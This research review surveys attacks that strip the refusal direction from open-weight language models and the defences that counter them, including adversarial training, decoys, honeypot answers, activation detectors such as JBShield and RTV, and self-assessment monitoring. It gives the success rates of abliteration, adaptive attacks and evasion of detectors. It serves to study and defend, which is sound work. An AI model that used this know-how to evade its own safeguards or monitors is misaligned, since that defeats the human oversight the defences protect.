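Removing several directions worked better than removing one on every model. Part of the gain may come from the search, which tried many combinations and had a judge rate the results, since the single direction had no comparable search. The single-direction results may also be too low, because Piras and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for Llama 2 7B. But on Llama 3, even the smallest combination they tried reached 82%, so the gap there is probably too large for these problems to explain.

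Holding the weights gives an attacker a much smaller advantage when the baseline is the best text attack. On Llama 3, an attack on the weights beat GCG by 86 percentage points but did 3 points worse than the adaptive prompt attack. Across the seven ordinary models, removing several directions did between 3 points worse and 12 points better than the best text attack. On the hardened Mistral, it did 24 points better. Holding the weights seems to help most when a model resists prompts well.

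Removing the directions also saves an attacker work that success rates don't measure. The text attacks need a new suffix fitted to each request, but after the edit the attacker can ask any number of questions in plain language.

### What if the attacker can also fine-tune?

Fine-tuning also works for any number of questions, so it is the main alternative to editing out a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues estimate that their edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edit needs harmful requests but no harmful answers to train on. They conclude that it "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open models, since people already knew how to jailbreak them by fine-tuning.

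Knowledge of refusal could matter more if developers managed to block fine-tuning. Two training methods, TAR and SEAM, aim to do this: TAR tries to make refusal survive fine-tuning, and SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, removed refusal directions from protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B without any fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, they got these success rates:

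| Protection | No attack | One edit, chosen on other requests | Best of 96 edits for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |

The headline results in the last column apply only if the attacker tries 96 edited models on every question and recognises the best answer. With a single edit, the attack still defeats SEAM but barely affects TAR. The results for TAR are also uncertain because Kuo and colleagues report 33% for the full attack on HarmBench in one table and 77% in another.

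Attackers may not need this workaround, because fine-tuning often still defeats the protection. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed such protections. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including one protected with TAR, and at least one attack scored above 0.74 on each model.

Fine-tuning can also teach the model new skills, which removing refusal can't do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before releasing these open-weight models, the company fine-tuned adversarial versions of the larger one to see whether an attacker could make it highly capable in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks.

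Mechanistic knowledge mainly saves money and effort for someone who can already fine-tune. It could make more difference to people who can't, because one person can edit a model and share it with everyone else. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated", the usual name for a model with its refusal direction removed. The count also covers tags such as "uncensored", so some of these models may have been fine-tuned instead.

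Companies also sell edited models. A start-up called Abliteration released a version of the open model GLM-5.3 about a month after the original's release, according to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company says it removed refusal by orthogonalization, the kind of edit that Arditi and colleagues described, and kept the model's reasoning and coding abilities.

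### Why developers can't recall released weights

When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but couldn't delete the copies people already had.

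The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the host of a closed model can patch it for everyone at once, while the developer of an open model can't make users install an update. If the yoga-refusing model were open and its developer released a version with a more robust refusal, anyone who wanted yoga tips would keep the old one. Defences for open models therefore have to be in the weights before release and withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

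Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing refusal reveals less. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering out whole areas of science gave more durable protection than filtering out toxic text. But the results are mixed, and one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective.

A company that hosts its model has more ways to stop attacks, because users' requests and the model's replies pass through its computers. It can filter both, check who its customers are and suspend accounts. It can also adjust the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a method that does this to make replies safer without retraining the model. People who download a model can use the same safeguards, but they can also switch them off.

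Keeping a model's weights on a company's servers doesn't fully protect it if customers can fine-tune it. They can change the weights without seeing them, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies have weakened closed models' safeguards this way.

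## How do defenders use the same findings to harden models?

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Finding the attacks takes most of the compute. R2D2, a method from 2024, runs GCG throughout training and needs about 2,570 passes through the model per training step, compared with two for ordinary fine-tuning. If jailbreaks work mainly by weakening the refusal direction, the developer can skip the search for attacks and weaken that direction itself.

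### Simulating a jailbreak during training

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first number of an activation carried the refusal signal, and a harmful request was at (3.5, 2). An attacker has to search for text that lowers the first number, but a developer can subtract 3.5 from it directly, then train the model until it also refuses when the activation is (0, 2). The model can learn this only if something else in its activations still marks the request as harmful. If training succeeds, refusal no longer depends on that one signal, and an attack that weakens only that signal should fail.

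For the yoga-refusing model, the developer would remove the signal while the model reads yoga questions and train the model to apologise anyway. The training would also include ordinary questions with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Yu and colleagues gave three reasons to think that this simulation resembles real attacks. First, in three models, successful attacks of four kinds moved activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Second, resetting the signal to its usual level for harmful requests stopped the attacks, though this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a strong refusal signal makes models refuse almost anything. Third, when they compared the refusal direction from the last few layers with 99 random directions, it ranked close to the most damaging change. This is limited support for their description of it as close to the worst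 case, because 99 directions are a small sample of a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Refusal feature adversarial training

Yu and colleagues named their method ReFAT. For a harmful request $x_h$ with refusal $y_r$, and a harmless request $x_u$ with helpful answer $y_u$, training minimises the average of

$$-\,p\log P(y_r \mid x_h, \text{signal removed}) \;-\; (1-p)\log P(y_r \mid x_h) \;-\; \log P(y_u \mid x_u)$$

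where $p$ is the probability of removing the signal from a harmful request. Because training changes the activations, the program recomputes the refusal direction every few steps. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates were:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Passes per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 2 |
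| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,572 |
| Attacks on the embeddings | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 22 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 2.5 |

ReFAT outperforms other methods most clearly against removal of the refusal direction, the attack it trains against. Two other methods did slightly better against GCG, but they used about nine times as much computation per training step.

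Ordinary refusal training on the same requests and replies, without removing the refusal signal, tests how much a simpler method can achieve. It barely helped on Llama. On Mistral 7B, it cut PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 43.4%, while ReFAT cut it to 21.8%, so the simpler method achieved just over half of ReFAT's reduction.

The side effects looked small. Llama's MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.2, and the model still answered about 97% of harmless requests from XSTest, a set of questions worded to look dangerous. But the training data included 150 other XSTest questions, which probably raised that figure. Some GCG suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied language.

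*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) later tested a released ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B and found less favourable results. Removing the refusal direction worked only 4.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% on the original model, and PAIR's success rate fell from 55.1% to 30.0%. But GCG succeeded 30.6% of the time, slightly more than on the original model, and the ReFAT version answered only 60.4% of the XSTest questions, down from 94.8%. The paper promotes a rival defence, but the over-refusal it found is too large to dismiss for that reason.

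### Latent adversarial training

At each step, latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a change to the model's hidden activations that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. The method doesn't use any finding about refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how LAT affects the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B.

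They paired harmful requests with harmless ones, took the difference in activations for each pair, and measured how much of the variation lay along its two main axes. Then they removed each model's own refusal direction and tried 520 harmful requests:

| Training | Variation along two main axes | Requests still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 54% | 20.4% |
| Attacks on the embeddings | 49% | 38.1% |
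| LAT | 74% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. The LAT model resisted removal of directions taken from the other models better than removal of its own. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most damaging for all three models, so this kind of hardening may give an attacker a cleaner direction to remove. However, the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is within the margin of error. It shows that LAT didn't protect the model against removal of its own direction, but not that LAT made the model weaker.

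Results for LAT on Llama 3 8B vary widely between studies. After the refusal direction was removed, the attack success rate was 6.8% in tests by Muhamed and colleagues, 45% in tests by Yu and colleagues, and 91% in the paper introducing DeepRefusal, a later defence. Yu and colleagues found that the LAT model answered 98% of borderline harmless questions, whereas Muhamed and colleagues found 20.8%. The teams may have used different versions of the model, and they removed the direction in different ways. Success rates for these defences are therefore best compared within one study.

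### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which extends ReFAT's idea in two ways. It removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, including tokens of the reply, so the model has to recover from a failure at any point. It also imitates a prefill attack by putting the opening of a harmful answer into some training examples and training the model to refuse from there. The second technique comes from earlier work and requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

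Tests on Llama 3 8B separate the two contributions:

| Training | Code obfuscation | GCG | Direction removed | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 87.1% | 24% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 58.8% | 62% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings only | 46.7% | 50% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With direction removal only | 5.2% | 50% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

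The simpler technique alone stops prefill attacks, and removing the direction provides most of the protection against code obfuscation. Defending against GCG required both. These results are better evidence that an internal finding helped than a comparison with an undefended model would be, because each row reflects a change to a known part of the training.

DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% on average across four models. It also seems less dependent on English than ReFAT. On requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, the hardened models complied at most 5.9% of the time. Its main failure was against code obfuscation on Mistral 7B, which still worked 73.5% of the time, nearly as often as after ordinary refusal training (77.5%).

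The choice of direction also mattered. DeepRefusal computes the refusal direction once, before training, and keeps it fixed. When Xie and colleagues instead recomputed it during training, as ReFAT does, they found that the directions were unstable, and attacks that removed the refusal direction from the finished model succeeded 75.8% of the time. ReFAT itself may not have this problem, since the two methods differ in other ways.

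Llama's MMLU score hardly changed, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 6.27, so about two thirds of the loss came from the fine-tuning itself. Over-refusal depended on how often training removed the direction:

| How often training removed the direction | GCG success | Harmless requests refused |
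|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 20.0% |
| Half the time | 2% | 28.5% |
| Always | 0% | 49.5% |

Going from half to always gained almost nothing against GCG and added 21 percentage points of over-refusal.

### HARC

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both treat refusal as one signal. *HARC* trains both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal to be strong on harmful requests and weak on harmless ones. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, the penalty on a harmful request is

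$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

For illustration, if the target $m$ were 0.5 and a persona attack left harmfulness at 0.6 and refusal at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.4, all of it from refusal. The same penalty applies during the reply, in case the model detects the harm only after it starts writing.

The researchers describe this as coupling the two signals, but the formula raises each one independently. The two directions became more alike in the trained layers, so some coupling seems to emerge indirectly.

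For Llama 3.1 8B, the results averaged over four attacks (persuasion, rewriting, nested fiction and code obfuscation) were:

| Training | Attack success | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| Preference training | 6.7% | 48.8% | 64.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 66.6 |
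| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| HARC and preference training | 1.5% | 10.0% | 66.0 |

Circuit breakers, a 2024 defense, disrupt the activations that lead to harmful replies. HARC's main advantage over circuit breakers and preference training is that models using it refuse fewer harmless questions. On Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC cut attack success from 63.2% to 13.3% and over-refusal from 9.1% to 2.6%. Adding preference training to HARC on Qwen raised attack success to 26.0%, so the combination that worked best on Llama doesn't work best on every model.

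Ordinary fine-tuning achieved much of the reduction in attack success without using either direction. HARC had lower attack success and less over-refusal, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two directions, because HARC also penalises the model for changing its answers to harmless requests. That penalty alone could explain much of the lower over-refusal. A fairer comparison would add the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning.

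HARC's weak point was code obfuscation, which still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, compared with 35% before. The researchers think this is because both signals are almost absent on these prompts, so training has little to strengthen. They didn't test GCG. Someone with the weights can also undo HARC by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, so HARC is better suited to models that companies host themselves.

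### Varying how refusals begin

Labunets's work suggests a much simpler change, varying the opening words of the refusals used in training. The chemistry experiment suggested that such refusals are harder to remove. Labunets also looked for the pattern in the existing model, without new training. He chose sets of harmful requests that the model refused, with the openings of the paired refusals varying more in some sets than in others. In the more varied sets, the activations spread over more directions, and removing one direction increased harmful replies by less.

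The results for Llama 2 in Abbas and colleagues' study fit this explanation. Among the three models, the more concentrated a model's refusals were, the fewer it kept after removal. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and their training differed in ways other than how much it concentrated refusals.

Varying how refusals open should take little work, since a developer only has to rewrite the start of each one. Labunets measured refusal and harmfulness but not general ability, so the effect on general ability is still unknown. The experiments also didn't include ordinary jailbreaks, so the benefit against those is unknown too.

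### Changing activations while the model runs

A developer can also leave the weights alone and adjust the activations during each reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues do this by damping attention capture. *From Stories to Features*, published in October 2026, tests another such method. The researchers had language models write pairs of stories that contrast a concept with its opposite, such as refusing to help with a bioweapon and agreeing to help, and used the difference in average activations as a direction for the concept. The stories for all 1,036 concepts cost about $500.

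For each model, they picked the five concepts that GCG suffixes had shifted most and pushed the activation back towards the safe side just before the reply began. A judge scored how harmful the replies were, from 0 to 1:

| Model | GCG alone | Random direction added | Safety concept added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.091 |

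The method worked well on Qwen, moderately on Llama and hardly at all on Gemma, where GCG was already weak. On Qwen, a random push gave a third of the improvement, which suggests that GCG suffixes are partly just fragile. The researchers chose the concepts using the same attacks they then tested, so the method might work less well on new attacks.

On 100 ordinary harmless instructions, refusals rose to at most 0.6%. That is encouraging, but the test is easy, because none of the defences above would refuse many requests like "give three tips for staying healthy". Borderline questions, such as those in XSTest, would be a more informative test. It would also help to try the plain refusal direction in the same place, because if it worked as well, a dictionary of 1,036 concepts would be unnecessary for this purpose.

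Steering can make a model less useful. *HARC* tests CAST, an existing method that adds a refusal direction only when a request looks harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered attack success only from 43.0% to 35.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 10.9% to 28.3% and lowered the capability score from 66.8 to 55.9.

### Decoys and honeypots

A defender can also corrupt the comparison that attackers use to find the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues' method edits a small part of the network so that harmful requests also produce a large, irrelevant signal. The average difference the attacker measures between harmful and harmless requests then points mostly towards this signal, so removing that direction should leave the refusal mechanism working.

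With the defence in place, removing the measured direction succeeded less than 10% of the time on six model families. Each run of the method takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences in the study. Random decoys weren't enough. On Llama 3 8B, the attack worked 85.1% of the time with no defence, 72.3% with random decoys and 1.8% with optimised ones.

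The side effects on Llama were modest. The share of borderline harmless questions it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.89 to 7.38. A further edit raised the answer rate to 99.2%. The decoy is much less useful against attacks that reword a request. One such attack, PAIR, still succeeded 37.5% of the time, no better than on several of the trained defences.

*Snare* applies a similar idea to suffix searches. Light fine-tuning steers the search either into dead ends or towards suffixes with a recognisable pattern, which the defender can trace. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a decoy that tries to waste the attacker's effort during a conversation instead of refusing outright.

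Other defences try to make a model's answers useless when an attack succeeds. Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, wrote 5,000 nonsensical answers to harmful requests and trained models to prefer them to real ones if the safeguards failed. They combined this with circuit breakers. Attacks on Qwen3 8B succeeded slightly less often, and people who read the answers from attacks that still succeeded found them less usable.

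This approach draws little on research into the refusal direction, and it makes attack success rates scored by automated judges even less reliable. In one of Pandey and colleagues' examples, four automated judges rated a nonsensical answer harmful and a person didn't, so a defence that works could be scored as a failure.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that depends directly on knowledge of how attackers remove refusal. During training, a program simulates the removal and trains the model to give plausible but wrong answers once its refusal is gone. Separate penalties keep the released model's normal behaviour the same. Anyone who edited the refusal out of the yoga-refusing model would get yoga tips, but many of the tips would be wrong.

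A harmless experiment shows why training needs to simulate the removal of refusal. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a marker phrase, either with simulated removal or with ordinary training. With simulated removal, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies from the intact model and 99.98% after refusal was actually removed. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of replies before removal and 0.14% after.

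Seven of the eight models met the criteria that Russinovich had set in advance. In those seven, 51–90% of answers to new hazardous requests contained a serious error after the attack, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. By design, the defence does nothing against prompt jailbreaks. Repeated sampling can also still recover correct information from some models. Wrong answers can themselves be dangerous, for example when they give an incorrect chemical procedure, and Russinovich leaves open how to make sure that the errors are harmless.

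## Do defences built on these findings hold against attackers who know them?

The tests of DeepRefusal and HARC mostly used attacks designed before either defence existed. Once a defence is public, an attacker can design a new attack to get around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Suppose a developer trains the yoga-refusing model to refuse yoga questions hidden in stories, then tests it on a hundred such stories. The model may refuse all of them, but an attacker who knows about the training will try hiding the question in a poem instead.

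*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* points out that testing a model with chosen inputs gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. A low attack success rate can mean that the defence is strong, or that nobody tried the right attack.

### How a test can overstate a defence

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two defences meant to survive fine-tuning. Neither depends on the refusal direction, but the mistakes made in testing them could also affect tests of defences that do. Qi and colleagues mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their defences could withstand.

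*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and describes it as the first method to prove robust under the tests the paper considered. Qi and colleagues tested a version of TAR meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B. The protected model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, which is what guessing would give. They then reran three of the original attacks, five times each with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range they found, but the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's.

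RepNoise had a similar problem. Its developers' code always presented the fine-tuning data in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times. In some settings, the best run did about as much damage as an attack on an undefended model, and an attacker can choose to keep only that run.

Averaging over attacks can also hide a failure. TAR's developers reported an average over 28 attacks, but 20 of these used the same method on the same data with different settings. With $s_a$ for the success rate of attack $a$, the average and the worst case are

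$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{a=1}^{28} s_a, \qquad s_{\text{worst}} = \max_a s_a$$

If 27 attacks always fail and one always works, the average success rate is 3.6% and the worst case is 100%. The worst case matters more here, because an attacker who knows which attack works will use it. TAR's developers reported that one common form of fine-tuning largely broke the defence, though they didn't emphasise it.

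TAR left some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. An earlier version scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the usual chat format and read the whole reply. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning a model protected with RepNoise on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions, an ability it could hardly have learned from those examples.

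Qi and colleagues examined why TAR stopped some attacks and used what they learned to find an attack variation that beat it more consistently. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that simpler attacks raised attack success rates on defences of this type from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

A defence that only makes attacks harder can still be useful, so Qi and colleagues don't dismiss these defences as worthless. They ask developers to state which attacks a defence is meant to stop. They compare this with safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Hossain and colleagues released their tampering tests as a shared toolkit, which should at least reduce differences caused by each team writing its own version of an attack. But a fixed set of attacks becomes a less informative test once developers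 design defences to pass it.

### JBShield

The JBShield defence measures two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. A second component then adjusts the activations to push the model back towards a safe reply.

JBShield's developers did test an adaptive attack, and reported that it never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, note that the developers neither described that attack in detail nor released code for it. They designed their own attack on the same model, with full knowledge of the defence, and then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). An attack counted as a success only if it got past the defence and produced a harmful reply:

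| Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| JBShield, detection | Aimed at the refusal direction only | 6.1% |
| JBShield, detection | Designed with knowledge of JBShield | 53.4% |
| JBShield, detection and adjustment | Designed with knowledge of JBShield | 30.7% |
| RTV | Designed with knowledge of JBShield | 0% |
| RTV | Designed with knowledge of RTV | 7.0% |

The first two rows show that knowing about the refusal direction helped attackers little unless they also knew about the defence. JBShield caught nearly all the prompts designed from the refusal direction alone. The 53.4% success rate is the best of five tests, which averaged 46.2%. It also leaves out 12 of the 100 requests, for which the search found no candidate prompt, so the attack worked on about 47 requests in 100. When JBShield was recalibrated with more or fewer examples, the attack still succeeded 44–64% of the time.

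### The rebuilt defence

RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It learns the typical values for plain harmless requests and for plain harmful ones, and flags any prompt whose numbers are unlike both. It can let plain harmful requests through because the model should refuse them itself.

To decide what counts as unusual, RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the numbers normally vary and whether they vary together:

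$$d(\mathbf{f}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{f}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the prompt's set of readings, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average for a group of ordinary requests, and $\Sigma$ describes how the readings vary within that group. Suppose there are two readings with a correlation of 0.8, each with an average of 2 and a variance of 1. Prompts at (3, 3) and (3, 1) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.1 and the second about 3.2, because the readings usually rise and fall together. An attacker who controls only one of the readings tends to end up at a point like (3, 1).

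With a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary requests, RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to evade JBShield. With a stricter threshold of 1%, it caught 81%. Its results on older attacks, again at the 5% threshold, were mixed:

| Attack | Caught by JBShield | Caught by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 97% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
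| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

JBShield had an advantage in this comparison because its developers calibrate it on examples of each kind of attack, while RTV is set up without any jailbreak examples. A defender who tested only on these attacks would probably have chosen JBShield, at least against suffixes and fluent prompts.

The attack on RTV needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar think this is because the attacker's two aims conflict, since weakening refusal moves the readings away from those of an ordinary request. Most searches ran to or near the 600-step limit, so a larger budget might raise the 7% success rate. The successful searches finished early, which suggests that the increase would be small.

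However, an attacker may not need to defeat RTV this way. PAIR writes fluent prompts without access to the model's internals, and RTV missed 42% of them even though they were not designed to evade it. The 7% therefore describes RTV's resistance only to optimised suffixes, on one model with 8 billion parameters.

Derya and Sunar also designed both RTV and the attacks on it, as JBShield's developers had done with their own defence when they reported 0%. An independent team might find stronger attacks. Derya and Sunar cite Bailey and colleagues, who evaded similar detectors by attacking a model's embeddings, and Schwinn and Geisler, who raised attack success against circuit breakers to 100% with three changes to the original test. Derya and Sunar haven't tested RTV against embedding-space attacks, but anyone able to run those can usually switch a detector off.

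### A score can recognise harm and miss the attacks that work

A detector can also fail against attackers who know nothing about it, if its developers tested it on the wrong question. Developers often validate internal safety scores by checking how well they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of the kind the score should rank high does score above a randomly chosen case of the other kind. With $n_+$ cases of the first kind and $n_-$ of the second,

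$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\mathbf{1}\left[s_i > s_j\right]$$

where ties count as half. A perfect score gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards.

Suppose a detector scores how much a prompt resembles a question about yoga. Someone sends the yoga-refusing model five disguised yoga questions and two questions about tax:

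| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Yoga questions that the model refused | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Yoga questions that got tips | 0.6, 0.3 |
| Tax questions | 0.2, 0.1 |

Every yoga question scores above every tax question, so the score detects yoga questions with an AUROC of 1. It is bad at detecting which yoga questions succeed as jailbreaks. The successful question scores higher in only one of the six possible pairs of a successful and a refused question (0.6 against 0.5), which gives an AUROC of 0.17. A filter that blocks everything above 0.65 would stop two questions, both of which the model would have refused without it.

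Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found much the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful intent from the model's attention. A disguise can shift where a detector takes its reading, so they measured attention to a short learned vector always inserted at the same place before the request. They then ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each both plainly and inside one of five kinds of jailbreak wrapper.

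Wrapping harmful requests raised the share that got a harmful reply from 5% to 27%. The score's AUROC for detecting harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good. But among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was 0.220, meaning that successful attacks usually got lower scores for harmful intent than failed ones.

Luo and colleagues then set a threshold that blocked about 5.7% of harmless requests. The filter treated the wrapped harmful requests like this:

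| | Attacks that would have failed | Attacks that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 31 | 4 |
| Admitted | 42 | 23 |

The filter still helps. It stopped four of the 27 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would have stopped while turning away the same number of harmless users. But it adds less to the model's own refusals than its overall blocking rate suggests. It blocked 35 of the 100 attacks. If its mistakes had been independent of the model's, it would have blocked about 35% of the 27 successful attacks and let through about 18, but it let through 23.

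One plausible reason is that the filter and the model rely on related signals. If the model refuses requests with a strong harmfulness signal, those that get through will tend to have a weak one, and a filter that looks for the same signal will miss them too. The score also ranked successes below failures on plain requests (0.128, based on only five successes), so the wrappers alone didn't cause the reversal. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that wrapping weakens the features the score uses and separately changes whether the model complies.

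Other internal signals, including one based on the model's tendency to begin a refusal, gave similar results, with AUROCs for success of 0.145 to 0.248. The reversal was less consistent across attacks and models. It was strong for GCG (0.19) and AutoDAN (0.20), but the score was close to chance for PAIR and many-shot prompts (both 0.48). The score was also close to chance on Mistral, which answered 68% of the harmful requests without any wrapper.

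### Training on outcomes instead

Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal features, this time to predict whether attacks would succeed, and it did so with an AUROC of 0.930. The model's activations thus contained useful information about which attacks would work before the model produced any output. When the new classifier and the original filter admitted the same number of prompts, 6.2% of the wrapped harmful requests that got past the new classifier produced harmful replies, compared with 35.4% for the original filter.

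The classifier scored 0.930 on requests it hadn't seen, inside familiar kinds of wrapper. Its score fell to 0.875 with an unfamiliar kind of wrapper and to 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks, where a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt scored 0.651. Luo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kirch and colleagues in which probes trained to predict whether attacks succeed did worse than guessing on some new families of attack. Luo and colleagues didn't optimise prompts to fool the new classifier, so their results provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

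The labels are also uncertain. In the main test on Llama, an automated judge counted only 27 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests as successes, and a second judge accepted only 14 of those. The original score had an AUROC of 0.220 with either judge's labels, so the reversal doesn't depend on the choice of judge. But the AUROC of the classifier trained on outcomes fell to 0.883 with the second judge's labels.

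The same paper shows that a harmfulness detector can look robust when researchers encode only the harmful prompts. In that test, the original score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When the researchers encoded the harmless prompts too, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. The score had been detecting the encoding, which a simple measure of how random the characters looked also detected almost perfectly.

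### Interpretability in deployed safeguards

Companies that host their own models can run several safeguards together, including some that don't examine the model's internals. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

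On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out misuse that both systems miss. Unlike a filter on prompts, self-assessment can take the reply into account, so it doesn't have to predict from the prompt whether an attack will work. But a prompt that misleads the model might also distort its assessment.

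Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most flags can also be wrong. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones. The 5% rate used in the main tests of RTV would produce about 50,000 false ones. This is one reason to use such a detector to choose conversations for further checks instead of blocking everything it flags.

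Anthropic also uses tools that read activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

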